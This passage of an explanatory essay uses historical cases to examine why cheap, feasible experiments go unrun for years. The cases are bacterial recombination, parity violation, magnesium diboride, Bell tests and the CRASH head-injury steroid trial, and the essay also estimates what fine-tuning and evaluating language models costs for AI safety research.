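# Why cheap, feasible safety experiments go unrun for years

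## What makes an experiment late?

An experiment is late if someone runs it well after its tools, its question and an audience able to understand the answer all existed. Sociologists and historians of science have documented cases in several fields, some with delays of decades. These cases are relevant to AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, because many tests of AI systems cost little, yet some went unrun for years. Explaining such delays first requires a clear definition of "late", since nearly any discovery looks easy in hindsight.

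### Postmature and premature discoveries

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Postmature scientific discovery?* (Zuckerman and Lederberg, 1986), a three-page article in *Nature*. It introduced the term "postmature" for a discovery that people later judge could have been made sooner. Harriet Zuckerman was a sociologist of science and Joshua Lederberg a geneticist, and they had in mind Lederberg's own 1946 discovery, with Edward Tatum, that bacteria exchange genes.

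A discovery is postmature only if it meets three conditions. Scientists could have made it earlier with the methods they already had. Someone could have explained it in terms that working scientists of the time would understand. And those scientists could have appreciated its implications.

The last two conditions exclude premature discoveries, which were made but which other scientists ignored or resisted. The molecular geneticist Gunther Stent, in *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), called a discovery premature if nobody could connect its implications to accepted knowledge by a few simple inferences. His main example was Oswald Avery, who showed in 1944 that DNA carries hereditary traits from one bacterium to another. Geneticists knew of the result and discussed it, but they could do little with it because most of them thought DNA was a repeating chain of the same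 four units, no more able to carry information than starch. By 1950 Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of the four units differ between species. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that a virus infecting a bacterium sends in mostly its DNA and leaves most of its protein outside, and scientists' opinion of DNA changed within months. If Avery had done his work ten years earlier, it would probably just have gone unused for longer.

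The two claims also rest on different evidence. Prematurity is easier to show from the record, because the neglected paper exists. Postmaturity is what Zuckerman and Lederberg call "retrospective conjecture", because nobody did the work and a historian has to argue about what would have happened if somebody had. But judgments of prematurity can also depend on hindsight. The historian of science I. Bernard Cohen (1987) wrote to Zuckerman and Lederberg that many discoveries "ahead of their time" become visible only after a later discovery gives the old work a meaning that its author may never have seen in it. He accepted Mendel, whose work on heredity lay unused for 35 years, as a real case of prematurity.

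### Pauling's eleven years

Zuckerman and Lederberg borrowed their example from the chemist Linus Pauling. It is the alpha helix, a coil that many protein chains fold into. Pauling found it by building models, so his discovery was not strictly an experiment, but the dates are unusually clear.

Pauling spent part of the summer of 1937 trying to fold a chain of amino acids in a way that would match X-ray photographs of keratin, the protein of hair, but failed. In 1948, while recovering from a cold, he drew the chain on a sheet of paper and folded the paper into a tube, which gave him the helix, according to the Nobel Prize Museum's *Model of a helical molecular structure*. Pauling wrote in *The Molecular Basis of Biological Specificity* (1974) that he saw no reason why he could not have found it in 1937, rather than eleven years later "after a few hours of work".

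The main chemical fact was that the link between neighbouring amino acids is flat. Pauling dated the recognition of this to 1932, and his 1937 attempt already used flat links of the correct size. Hargittai and Hargittai, in *Structural helix*, trace the mathematics to a course Pauling took about 25 years before 1948, where he learned that repeating the same turn and the same shift along an axis always produces a helix.

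After the failure in 1937, Pauling decided that he needed better measurements of the small molecules that make up the protein chain, and his laboratory collected them until he moved to other work during the war. One could therefore argue that his tools were incomplete in 1937. But the measurements mostly confirmed the flat link he had already been using, so they mainly made him more confident in it.

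The photographs showed a pattern repeating every 5.1 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), but Pauling's helix repeated every 5.4. He went ahead anyway, and he and Francis Crick later separately explained the gap by a slight extra coiling of the helices. Lawrence Bragg, John Kendrew and Max Perutz, working on the same problem in Cambridge, published about twenty structures, all of them wrong. According to Pauling, they had assumed a whole number of amino acids in each turn and had not kept the link between amino acids flat.

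Zuckerman and Lederberg used the case as an example of scientists whose attention was elsewhere. That is only partly fair, since Pauling had worked directly on the problem and missed the answer. The successful attempt took "a few hours", but that is little indication of how hard it was to arrive at the right attempt.

### Ideas behind their time

The economist Alex Tabarrok described a similar idea in *Ideas Behind Their Time*, a 2010 post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He observed that people talk about ideas ahead of their time, and about ideas so much in the air that several people have them at once, but seldom about ideas that could have come much earlier. His main example was experimental economics, in which researchers watch how people choose, trade or bargain in a controlled setting, often with real money at stake. Tabarrok thought Adam Smith could have invented it in the eighteenth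 century, but it took off only in the 1960s with Vernon Smith.

The history is messier than that, as Tabarrok partly allowed. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, dates the start of modern experimental economics to 1931, when L. L. Thurstone asked people to choose between bundles of hats, shoes and coats. In January 1950, Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood had two people play what is now called the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times for pennies. Roth also gives a reason to doubt that Adam Smith could have started the field. Many of the early experiments tested precise predictions that economists didn't have until 1944, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published their book on game theory. Before then, much of what economists might have tested had not been stated precisely.

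In 1954, however, an experimenter named May reported that people's preferences can run in a circle, so that they choose A over B, B over C and C over A. His test involved no gambles and used nothing from the new theory. Roth notes that he could in principle have used it to test the older theory.

Experiments in economics came late partly because economists told one another that they were out of reach. Gunessee and Lane (2020), in *Is Economics An Experimental Science?*, read the introductions of 278 textbooks published between 1970 and 2019. The share that called economic experiments impossible, or said that nobody did them, peaked at 35 per cent in the early 1990s, some sixty years after Thurstone's experiment. They found no introduction before 2002 that mentioned such experiments without calling them rare or difficult.

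Tabarrok added that late ideas may stay late because anyone who proposes one has to explain why, if it is so good, nobody has done it already. An idea that became possible last year doesn't raise that question. If he is right, each year that nobody runs an easy experiment makes it look less worth running, which delays it further.

### Measuring a delay

Calling an experiment cheap, feasible and decisive is easy to do loosely, so each word needs a test that someone else could apply.

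An experiment was feasible at a given date if dated sources show that people were already using every instrument, material and method it needs, even if for other purposes. In *Epistemic standards for "Why did it take so long to invent X?"*, Jason Crawford, who blogs about the history of technology at The Roots of Progress, works through several inventions and insists on checking every part. He had once described the earliest forerunner of the bicycle as wood with iron tyres, both ancient technologies, but a reader pointed out that it reportedly had brass ball bearings, which were much newer.

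An experiment is cheap if a single research group could have run it with the money and working time it normally spends on one project. The group's other projects from the same years are the basis for comparison.

An experiment is decisive if every possible result would change what informed people believe or do. To check this, researchers can list the possible results beforehand and name the belief or decision each would change. Many good experiments fail this test because a null result, one that shows no effect, would not change anyone's beliefs or decisions. Lederberg's search for gene exchange in bacteria was one of these, since finding none would hardly have shown that it never happens.

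The delay is then the time from the earliest date on which all three of Zuckerman and Lederberg's conditions held to the date on which someone ran the experiment:

delay = date of the run − the latest of (date the tools existed, date scientists could have stated the question, date an audience could have appreciated the answer)

The three dates can be far apart, so it matters that the latest one is used. Cohen gave penicillin as an example of a postmature discovery, because Alexander Fleming, who noticed the mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, had almost all the technical means that Howard Florey's team used to turn it into a drug around 1940. But Cohen also thought the sulfa drugs and the first natural antibiotics had changed the outlook in between. If few people in 1928 could have seen why the mould was worth pursuing, most of the apparent delay disappears.

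The starting date is always a judgement. For the alpha helix, the delay is sixteen years if counted from 1932, when chemists recognised the flat link, and eleven if counted from Pauling's failed attempt. A historian who thinks nobody could have trusted the model without the later measurements would start in the 1940s and find a delay of a few years at most. The date for the audience is the least certain of the three, because it depends on how people would have reacted to a result they never saw, and hindsight makes that reaction easy to imagine.

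Crawford expects an invention to go on sale a decade or more after the technology that enables it, or two to three decades after the scientific discovery behind it. An experiment only has to work well enough to give an answer, whereas an invention has to be reliable and affordable before it counts, so even a shorter gap before an experiment is run needs an explanation.

### Proposed and unrun, or never thought of

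Some late experiments were proposed in print, but nobody ran them. Others were late because nobody had thought of them. The two kinds differ in the evidence that they were late and in the likely cause of the delay.

A published proposal proves that at least one person could state the question by the date it was published. This removes much of the guesswork about whether an experiment was late, though the delay can still be disputed because the tools may have come later. A proposal also rules out the simplest explanation for the delay, that no one had thought of the idea. The remaining question is why people who knew of the proposal did something else.

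If nobody thought of an experiment, no document records the idea, so the case that it was late rests on showing that people had all the pieces and that some belief kept them from putting the pieces together. *From Schizomycetes to Bacterial Sexuality*, a longer draft of Lederberg and Zuckerman's study, described gene exchange in bacteria as a problem "more difficult to perceive than to solve". The alpha helix falls between the experiments nobody thought of and those that someone thought of but didn't run, since Pauling had the question and tried to answer it.

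The causes that historians and sociologists propose fall into three groups. Conceptual causes are beliefs, labels or habits of thought that keep people from noticing a question or make its answer seem known. Social causes come from how science divides work and assigns credit, which can leave a test outside every field or bring little credit to whoever runs it. Incentive causes arise when the people able to run a test would gain nothing from the answer or might be harmed by it.

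### What it costs to test a language model

Most of these AI safety experiments concern language models, the programs behind chatbots. To build one, developers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and feed it text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network predicts each next token, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The first and largest stage, pretraining, repeats this over trillions of tokens. Midtraining continues the process for a shorter time on selected, higher-quality text. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant by training it on worked examples and rewarding good answers.

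The training stages differ greatly in size. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, 150 billion of midtraining and 45 billion of post-training for a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo, a model family whose makers publish their data and methods. Post-training, the stage that makes the model an assistant, uses under one per cent of the text.

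Researchers often measure cost in H100 hours, where one H100 hour is an hour's use of one Nvidia H100 chip. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model in about 56 days on 1,024 of these chips, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 an hour. Post-training used little text but took nine of those days, because the developers ran each stage several times to find good settings. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss took 2.1 million H100 hours, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), or about $4.2 million at the same price. Two dollars is still a fair round figure. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that H100 rents rose 40 per cent in 2026, while Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median posted price in November 2026 at $1.60 for a group of chips that includes the H100.

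Safety experiments seldom need anything on that scale. Three terms cover most of them:

- An evaluation is a standard set of tasks or questions that researchers give to a model to measure how it behaves. The model learns nothing from it.
- Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small, specific set of examples.
- An alignment experiment tests what makes a model more or less aligned, that is, more or less inclined to pursue what its developers and users intend. In a typical design, researchers train two copies that differ in one respect and give both the same evaluation.

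The Olmo figures give rough prices, because the computing needed for training grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens, the length of about a hundred novels, should take around two H100 hours, or four dollars. Failed attempts and repeats might multiply that by ten or fifty. An evaluation of a thousand short questions costs about as little, though tasks in which a model works for hours cost far more.

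Changing what a model reads earlier in its training costs more. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists a 9-billion-parameter model that its developers trained on a further 200 billion tokens in 1,350 H100 hours. That figure seems to be the running time of their eight chips rather than total chip-hours, since the Olmo arithmetic predicts about 10,000 chip-hours and eight times 1,350 is 10,800. The training would then have cost a little over $20,000.

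Even pretraining from scratch can be affordable if the model is small. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter Olmo model on 210 billion tokens, with ten separate experiments built into a single run, and compared it with the ordinary version. The method works only if the ten changes do not interfere with one another. By the same arithmetic, the run needed roughly 1,750 H100 hours, or $3,500, which is $350 per experiment. Small models use chips less efficiently, so the true figure is probably higher, but at these prices researchers' time is likely to cost more than the chips.

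## Why did physicists and biologists leave easy experiments undone for decades?

Even a cheap experiment goes unrun if the people able to run it think they know the answer. Four well-documented cases from biology and physics show what such people believed in the years before someone ran a fairly simple test. The work took between a long weekend and about two years. Some of the delays were shorter than they first appear.

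### Sex in bacteria

For about seventy years, most bacteriologists believed that a bacterium reproduces only by splitting in two, so that each cell gets all its genes from one parent. Sexual reproduction shuffles genes, so offspring can combine traits from both parents, which biologists call recombination. In spring 1946, Lederberg and the biochemist Tatum tested whether the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* also recombines genes.

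Their method relied on nutritional mutants. An ordinary *E. coli* cell can live on little more than sugar and salts, because it makes its own vitamins and amino acids. A mutant that cannot make one of these nutrients grows only if the experimenter supplies it. If one strain cannot make nutrient A and another cannot make nutrient B, neither grows on a plate that lacks both. But if the strains exchange genes, a few cells will be able to make both nutrients, and each will grow into a visible colony, so the experimenter can detect even one such cell among billions.

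The weakness of this design is that mutations sometimes reverse themselves. A cell that regains the ability to make A by chance looks just like one that got it from a partner, and Lederberg had recently lost a project on bread mould to this problem. Lederberg (1986), in *Forty years of genetic recombination in bacteria*, describes the remedy, which was to use double mutants:

1. One strain cannot make nutrients A and B, and the other cannot make C and D.
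2. The experimenter spreads each strain separately on plates that lack all four nutrients. A cell can grow there only if both its mutations reverse. If each reversal happened in one cell in ten million, both together would happen in one in a hundred trillion, which is far more cells than a plate holds.
3. The experimenter spreads the two strains together on the same kind of plate. Colonies that appear only when the strains are mixed must come from some interaction between them.
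4. The experimenter checks those colonies for other traits that differed between the parents, such as resistance to a virus. New combinations of these traits are evidence that the strains exchanged genes.

The fourth step mattered because cells of the two strains might have been growing side by side and feeding each other. The French microbiologist André Lwoff raised this objection when Lederberg presented the work in July 1946. Another scientist at the meeting, Max Zelle, then helped Lederberg isolate single cells under a microscope, and the remaining doubts mostly faded.

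Lederberg had written down the design on 8 July 1945, as a 20-year-old medical student at Columbia. Double mutants were tedious to make, but Tatum already had some, so Lederberg wrote to him that September and joined him at Yale in March 1946. They began serious attempts at crossing in mid-April. Zuckerman and Lederberg date the first success to early May, but Lederberg checked his notebooks for *Genetic Recombination in Escherichia coli* (1996) and dated the first clear one to 2 June. Each run took one night, and by 19 June he had repeated the experiment a dozen times.

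Zuckerman and Lederberg think the experiment was feasible in principle by 1908, when Browning used drug resistance to pick out rare cells, though he worked on a different organism and found nothing. Counting from 1908, the delay was 38 years. However, they claim that geneticists would have understood a positive result in the 1930s, and counting from then, the delay was between seven and sixteen years.

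Some biologists did think of the question. *Genetic Recombination in Bacteria* (Lederberg, 1987) mentions two competent attempts to cross bacteria, published in 1937 and 1942. Both were negative, but neither had a way to select the rare offspring, so both would have missed any exchange that happened in fewer than about one cell in a thousand.

#### Why bacteriologists did not look

Much of the explanation is that bacteriologists had come to assume that any variation they saw was contamination. In the mid-nineteenth century many scientists thought that the different shapes of bacteria were one organism changing form. The botanist Ferdinand Cohn concluded in 1872 that the shapes were fixed, and in 1881 Robert Koch introduced a simple way to grow pure cultures. Medical bacteriology grew out of these two advances, but so did the assumption about contamination. In a crossing experiment, a researcher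 mixes two strains and then looks for unusual cells, which to someone trained in Koch's methods would have looked like a way to produce errors.

The reputation of research on bacterial mating also discouraged scientists. Earlier reports of it had mostly come from contaminated cultures, and Lederberg recalled that people usually mocked such claims. Scientists have good reason to avoid problems known for results that nobody can repeat.

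Cohn also named the group Schizomycetes, or "fission fungi", in 1875. The name made an untested belief part of the definition, and every student of bacteriology learned it. Lederberg's course in medical bacteriology began within days of his July 1945 notes, and he thought hearing the standard teaching may have prompted the notes.

The question was also outside the usual work of both bacteriologists and geneticists. Bacteriologists mostly worked on disease and had little interest in how bacteria reproduce. Geneticists worked on larger organisms, such as fruit flies and maize, whose offspring they could easily examine.

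The case of Martinus Beijerinck, who worked in Delft in the early twentieth century, helps separate these causes a little. He rejected the doctrine that bacteria never vary, followed research on plant hybrids, and developed culture methods that anticipated the ones Lederberg would use. Neither the disciplinary gap nor the fear of variation held him back, yet he never looked for crossing, because he too accepted that bacteria only divide. This suggests that the belief was an obstacle in its own right. But this is only one person, and Lederberg noted that Beijerinck was busy founding another field.

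#### Who could afford to try

The experiment would have been a poor choice for a doctoral student who needed a thesis, because a negative result would have proved little. Lederberg was working toward a medical degree, which didn't require a thesis, and he expected to come across something interesting even if the main search failed. Tatum had other projects under way and could spare a little time and money for an experiment that was unlikely to succeed. Zuckerman and Lederberg conclude that risky problems fall to people who are well established or who have little at stake. The experiment succeeded so well that Yale enrolled Lederberg retroactively and accepted the work as his doctoral dissertation.

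This explains who ran the experiment better than it explains when, because there were also medical students and secure professors in 1910 and 1925. The main change by 1945 was that the answer mattered more, because Avery's work on DNA the year before had made people ask whether bacteria have genes like those of other organisms.

### Left and right in the weak force

A process conserves parity if its mirror image could also happen in nature. Gravity and electromagnetism have this symmetry, and until 1956 nearly every physicist assumed that the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay, had it too. Forman (1982) writes in *Parity* that physicists saw the preference for right over left as a human convention, because no experiment had ever required the distinction. Eugene Wigner had brought parity into quantum mechanics in 1927, and it explained so much about atoms that it soon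 seemed beyond question.

A puzzle about two particles, then called tau and theta, prompted a test of parity. The particles had the same mass and lifetime, which suggested that they were one particle, but they decayed into products of opposite parity. Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang saw that the puzzle would disappear if the weak force violated parity. Lee asked Chien-Shiung Wu, a leading expert on radioactive decay, whether anyone had tested this. According to San José State University's account, she knew of no such test and lent him a compilation of results almost a thousand pages long. Lee and Yang spent two weeks searching it and found no test.

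Lee and Yang (1956), in *Question of Parity Conservation in Weak Interactions*, explained why so many experiments could not have detected a violation of mirror symmetry. Suppose that beta decay, in which a nucleus emits an electron, comes partly from an interaction of strength C that has mirror symmetry and partly from one of strength C′ that does not. The quantities that physicists had measured, such as the electrons' energies, depend only on |C|² + |C′|², so any mixture of the two interactions can give the same data. To detect a violation, an experiment has to measure something that depends on the product CC′. This requires comparing quantities whose relation changes in a mirror, such as the direction of the nucleus's spin and the direction of the emitted electron.

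They proposed lining up the spins of radioactive cobalt nuclei and counting electrons at different angles θ from the spin. The expected number is proportional to

(1 + α cos θ) sin θ

where α is zero if the decay conserves parity. If α is not zero, more electrons come out on one side than on the other. In a mirror the spin reverses but the electrons' direction along the spin axis does not, so the mirror image would show a process that never happens.

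Wu started work in late May 1956, before the paper was submitted, and cancelled a trip abroad to do it. The difficult part was cooling the cobalt, whose nuclei stay lined up only within about a hundredth of a degree of absolute zero, so she worked with low-temperature specialists at the National Bureau of Standards in Washington. They kept one electron counter fixed and reversed the direction of the spins. By the turn of the year they had a clear asymmetry, with more electrons leaving in the direction opposite to the spin.

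At Columbia, Richard Garwin, Leon Lederman and Marcel Weinrich heard about Wu's early data on Friday 4 January 1957 and had their own result by the following Tuesday. Franklin (2005), in *The Violation of Parity Conservation*, reports that Lederman phoned Lee early in the morning to tell him, "Parity is dead." The three physicists used a beam of muons, heavier relatives of the electron that are produced when particles called pions decay. If that decay violates parity, the muons emerge with their spins already lined up, so the experiment needs no cooling. They stopped the muons in a block of material, turned their spins with a magnetic field and counted the electrons from their decay. The count rose and fell as the spins turned, whereas parity conservation predicted a constant rate.

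#### Bets, hints and an older proposal

Before these results, physicists were confident that parity would hold. Richard Feynman bet fifty dollars to one on it, and Felix Bloch offered to bet his hat. Wolfgang Pauli wrote that he did not believe God was "a weak left-hander". Two days later, according to APS's *October 1956* (2022), he heard about Wu's data and wrote again to ask how certain it was. Valentine Telegdi confirmed the muon result at Chicago with Jerome Friedman. In a 2002 interview quoted in *Wu Experiment*, he said his senior colleagues had all opposed the work, asking why "waste your time on such an unlikely thing".

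Evidence of parity violation had existed since 1928. Richard Cox and two colleagues in New York bounced electrons from radium off two gold targets in turn, and found that their counts differed between left-handed and right-handed arrangements of the path. Their counters were unreliable, but Cox's student Carl Chase used a better instrument and saw the effect in nearly every reading. Electrons from beta decay emerge with their spins lined up along their motion, which violates parity, and the double bounce had revealed this alignment. Neither the experimenters nor anyone else made the connection, which made this a premature discovery in Stent's terms. Bernard Kurrelmeyer, one of the experimenters, later told Franklin that their understanding of parity had been "nearly nil".

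In 1950, Edward Purcell and Norman Ramsey argued that experiments should test the assumption that parity is conserved. They looked for a separation of electric charge inside the neutron, which parity conservation forbids, and found none. Lee and Yang called this result the most accurate support for parity conservation in the strong and electromagnetic forces, but the measurement was far too coarse to show a violation by the weak force.

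The assumption was almost thirty years old, but the experiments that tested it had been feasible for only five or six years. Physicists at Oxford first lined up cobalt-60 nuclei in 1951, and the muon experiment needed a kind of accelerator that Columbia didn't have until about 1950.

### A superconductor on the shelf

Magnesium diboride is a black powder made from two common elements. Chemists had described it by the early 1950s, and some laboratories kept it on their shelves for decades, according to Scientific American's *Low-Temperature Superconductivity Is Warming Up*. In January 2001, Jun Akimitsu of Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan announced that it is a superconductor, carrying electric current without resistance, below 39 kelvins (−234 °C). The previous record for a similar compound was about 23 kelvins.

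Testing magnesium diboride for superconductivity is simple. The experimenter cools a sample and measures its resistance or its response to a magnet. Liquid hydrogen, at 20 kelvins, is cold enough. In 1957 R. M. Swift and D. White even measured the compound's heat capacity while cooling it through the critical temperature. Their table runs from about 18 to 305 kelvins and reports no sign of a transition, as Bud'ko and Canfield (2015) point out in *Superconductivity of magnesium diboride*. A superconductor's heat capacity jumps at the critical temperature, but the jump in magnesium diboride is smaller than usual and the old measurements were sparse. Swift and White, who published in a chemistry journal, probably had a superconducting sample and did not know it.

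One reason nobody checked is that it looked like the wrong sort of material. The standard theory of superconductivity, which John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published in 1957, gives the critical temperature as

T = 1.13 (ħω/k) exp(−1/NV)

where ω is a typical frequency at which the atoms vibrate, N measures how many electrons are available to form pairs, V is the strength of the attraction that pairs them, and ħ and k are constants of nature. Because N and V are in the exponent, small changes matter a great deal. Raising NV from 0.3 to 0.4 more than doubles the critical temperature.

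Researchers could raise the vibration frequency (ω) by using light elements and the density of electron states (N) by using transition metals such as niobium, but the attraction between electrons (V) was hard to predict. They therefore concentrated on transition metals. Magnesium diboride contains none, and its N is low. Its critical temperature is high because one vibration of the boron atoms produces an unusually strong attraction between electrons. *Design for a Room Temperature Superconductor* describes it as a "completely wrong kind of material" by the knowledge of the time, and says that by the late 1970s some physicists thought no superconductor would ever work above about 30 kelvins.

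The best-known guidelines came from Bernd Matthias, who made hundreds of new materials and summed up what he had learned from them in his "rules". The rules alone don't explain why experiments went undone. Maple, who worked in the same field, considers some of them well founded in *Epilogue* (2015) and says that Matthias himself was interested in oxides, which people following his rules would have avoided.

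A competing explanation is that magnesium diboride was hard to make. Physics Today's *New Conventional Superconductor Found with a Surprisingly High Tc* (2001) asked two veterans how Matthias and John Hulm, who had found several superconducting borides in the early 1950s, could have missed it. Ted Geballe suspected that their procedures would have oxidized the magnesium. Zachary Fisk pointed out that Matthias used an arc furnace, in which magnesium evaporates long before boron melts. These difficulties may well explain why the people making new superconductors never made magnesium diboride, but not why nobody cooled a sample that somebody else had made. By 2001 anyone could buy the powder for under two dollars a gram.

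Bud'ko and Canfield favour preconceptions as the cause, though they call this a conjecture. They also discuss a similar case, in which chemists made and described certain copper oxides but never cooled them below 78 kelvins, about as cold as liquid nitrogen gets. Almost a decade later, in 1986, physicists found that these oxides were high-temperature superconductors. In both cases the people who had the material were not looking for superconductivity, so a gap between disciplines may have mattered as much as any mistaken rule.

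Akimitsu's group found the effect while looking for something else. They were testing compounds of magnesium, boron and a transition metal such as titanium. The results improved as they reduced the amount of transition metal, and the best sample had none. After Akimitsu announced the finding, a group at Iowa State University took only three weeks to make pure samples and post a paper showing that the atoms' vibrations were responsible.

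The delay was about 47 years, by far the longest of the four on any strict count. But before anyone ran it, this test was also the least decisive of the four. Canfield, Bud'ko and Finnemore emphasise in *An Overview of the Basic Physical Properties of MgB2* that nobody had predicted the result. A negative result for one more compound would have interested almost no one, and a physicist in 1960 had thousands of other powders to choose from. The missed opportunity was a broad, cheap survey of known compounds, including the unpromising ones.

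### Bell's inequality

Quantum mechanics predicts that two particles created together can give matching results when measured far apart. In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that the theory must therefore be incomplete. A natural way to complete it was to suppose that each particle carries hidden instructions from the start. Most physicists considered the dispute philosophical because it seemed to make no difference to any experiment. Many also believed John von Neumann had proved in 1932 that hidden instructions were impossible.

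John Bell, a physicist at the European laboratory CERN, showed in 1964 that an experiment could tell the difference. The argument is short in the form that John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt gave it in 1969. Two detectors each measure one photon, or particle of light, from a pair, and each records +1 or −1. Each detector has two possible settings. If the photons carry instructions for every setting, and the setting on one side cannot affect the result on the other, then each pair has four fixed answers: A and A′ on the left, B and B′ on the right. It follows that

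A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′) = +2 or −2

because B and B′ are either equal or opposite, which makes one of the brackets zero and the other +2 or −2. The average over many pairs must therefore lie between −2 and +2. Quantum mechanics predicts that it can reach about 2.83.

Much of the equipment for a test existed by 1967. At Berkeley, Carl Kocher and Eugene Commins had built an apparatus in which calcium atoms each emitted two photons in quick succession. Each photon reached a polariser, a filter that transmits light vibrating in one direction, and electronic counters recorded when both got through. Kocher and Commins confirmed that the photons usually passed together when the polarisers were parallel and hardly ever when at right angles.

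The earlier experiment measured only at 0 and 90 degrees. Hidden instructions can reproduce the results at those angles, and differ from quantum mechanics only at angles in between. The polarisers were also too inefficient, so Clauser and the graduate student Stuart Freedman had to build large new ones from stacks of glass plates. They needed about two years to get the experiment working, and then collected roughly 200 hours of data.

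Freedman derived a convenient version of the inequality for this set-up. If R(φ) is the rate of joint detections with the polarisers at angle φ to each other, and R₀ is the rate with both polarisers removed, hidden instructions require that

|R(22.5°) − R(67.5°)| / R₀ ≤ 0.25

Quantum mechanics predicts 0.354 for perfect equipment and somewhat less for real polarisers. In 1972, Freedman and Clauser reported a value of 0.300 ± 0.008, which exceeds the limit by about six times the uncertainty.

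The test came at most five years late, counting from the 1967 apparatus, and construction took much of that time. The longer delay was in finding Bell's theorem, which needs only simple algebra and quantum predictions that physicists could have calculated in 1935. Few were looking for a testable difference because so many thought the question was settled.

#### What the test did to Clauser's career

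Clauser came across Bell's paper while he was a graduate student in astrophysics at Columbia. He asked Wu whether her earlier measurements on pairs of photons could settle the question, but they could not. He then went to Berkeley to do radio astronomy under Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate, who let him spend part of his time on the Bell test. As with Lederberg and Tatum, a young outsider had the idea, and an established scientist was secure enough to let him pursue it.

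Clauser later recalled that when he described his plans to Feynman, Feynman told him to come back once he had found an error in the predictions of quantum mechanics. Clauser applied for university posts without success, worked on plasma physics at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and never held a permanent professorship. In 2022 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for his experiments testing quantum mechanics.

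Freedman did the same experiment for his doctoral thesis, then moved to mainstream nuclear and particle physics and became a professor at Berkeley, while Clauser kept working on the foundations of quantum mechanics. Two careers prove little, but they suggest that specialising in such questions was riskier than running one test.

### How strongly each case supports each cause

| Case | Delay | Cause with the best support | Strength of support |
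|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial recombination | 38 years from 1908, or 7 to 16 from the 1930s | Belief that bacteria only divide, reinforced by their name | Strong |
| Parity violation | 5 or 6 years | Belief that the weak force must obey mirror symmetry | Strong |
| Magnesium diboride | About 47 years | Beliefs about what a good superconductor contains | Moderate |
| Bell's inequality | Up to 5 years for the test, about 30 for the theorem | A topic that most physicists thought settled or unscientific | Moderate |

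Unquestioned assumptions are the best-supported explanation overall. In the parity case, the evidence dates from the time and consists of bets and a literature survey that found no test where everyone had assumed there was one. The evidence in the bacterial case relies more on memory, because one of its two historians made the discovery, but the label and the textbooks are on record, and Beijerinck's example supports the same explanation. For magnesium diboride, much of the delay could be because the compound was hard to make and there were so many alternatives.

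The evidence that gaps between disciplines delayed these experiments is moderate in the bacterial case and weaker for magnesium diboride, where it is a plausible guess that the people who had the powder were not the ones looking for superconductors. Such gaps explain little of the delay in testing parity, because Wu knew the relevant experiments as well as anyone and also had not noticed that none of them tested it.

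Bacterial sex and the foundations of quantum mechanics had bad reputations as topics, which clearly discouraged people from studying them. The evidence that career position caused the delay is weaker. It helps explain why Lederberg and Clauser were the ones to try, but people in similar positions had been around for years.

Some causes also last longer than others once someone has stated the question. Lederberg had his answer eleven months after he wrote down the design, and Wu had hers about six months after Lee and Yang submitted their paper. Bell's question was in print for eight years before anyone answered it, and for the first five no one had published a practical design. An assumption holds researchers back much less once someone points out that it is untested, but working on an unpopular topic is nearly as risky after a proposal is published as it was before.

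## Why did medicine and forensic science go so long without testing their own practices?

Physicists who had trusted mirror symmetry lost little more than bets when Wu published her result. Doctors, nurses and fingerprint examiners have more to lose from a test of their everyday methods. In medicine and forensic science, the people who control the patients, specimens and skills needed for a test are often the people whose work would be tested. This conflict of interest explains some long delays well but hardly explains others.

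### Steroids after a head injury

After a severe blow to the head, the brain can swell inside the skull, and the rising pressure reduces its blood supply. Doctors expected corticosteroids to help because these drugs reduce inflammation, and experiments on animals were encouraging. According to *Therapy of traumatic brain injury by modern agents and traditional Chinese medicine*, doctors have used the drugs on brain injuries for more than forty years.

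The first large drug trial in head injury began only in 1999, according to *Recent advances in traumatic brain injury*. The UK's Medical Research Council funded the trial, called CRASH. Doctors at 239 hospitals enrolled adults who had injured their heads in the previous eight hours and were not fully conscious. Half, chosen at random, received the corticosteroid methylprednisolone for 48 hours, starting with two grams in the first hour. The others received a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who had received which.

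The organisers planned to enrol 20,000 patients. *Critical care management of severe traumatic brain injury in adults* reports that they stopped at 10,008, after the committee monitoring the data showed them the interim results in May 2004. Within two weeks of injury, 1,052 patients on the steroid had died (21.1 per cent), against 893 on placebo (17.9 per cent). That is one extra death for about every 31 people treated. By six months the death rates were 25.7 and 22.3 per cent, according to *Clinical Management in Traumatic Brain Injury*. The share of patients who were dead or severely disabled was also higher with the steroid (38.1 per cent against 36.3), but chance could explain a difference that small.

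Nobody knows why the drug killed people. Hospitals in the trial did not systematically treat the drug's known side effects, such as high blood sugar and weakened immunity, so better care might have prevented some of the deaths.

#### Why small trials had not settled it

Smaller trials could not reliably detect a difference of this size. If each group in a trial has n patients and the true death rates are p₁ and p₂, chance makes the measured difference vary by about

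√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

With 100 patients in each group and the death rates from CRASH, the standard error of the difference in death rates is 5.6 percentage points, which is larger than the 3.2-point difference itself. A trial of that size would have less than one chance in ten of giving a statistically significant result. More than a quarter of the time, fewer patients would die in the steroid group, and the drug would look helpful. A trial needs about 2,400 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the harm.

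Doctors' own experience was an even weaker guide. Of fifty such patients a year, about nine would die anyway and one or two more would die because of the steroid. Doctors couldn't tell which deaths the steroid had caused, so they could prescribe it for a whole career without noticing any evidence against it.

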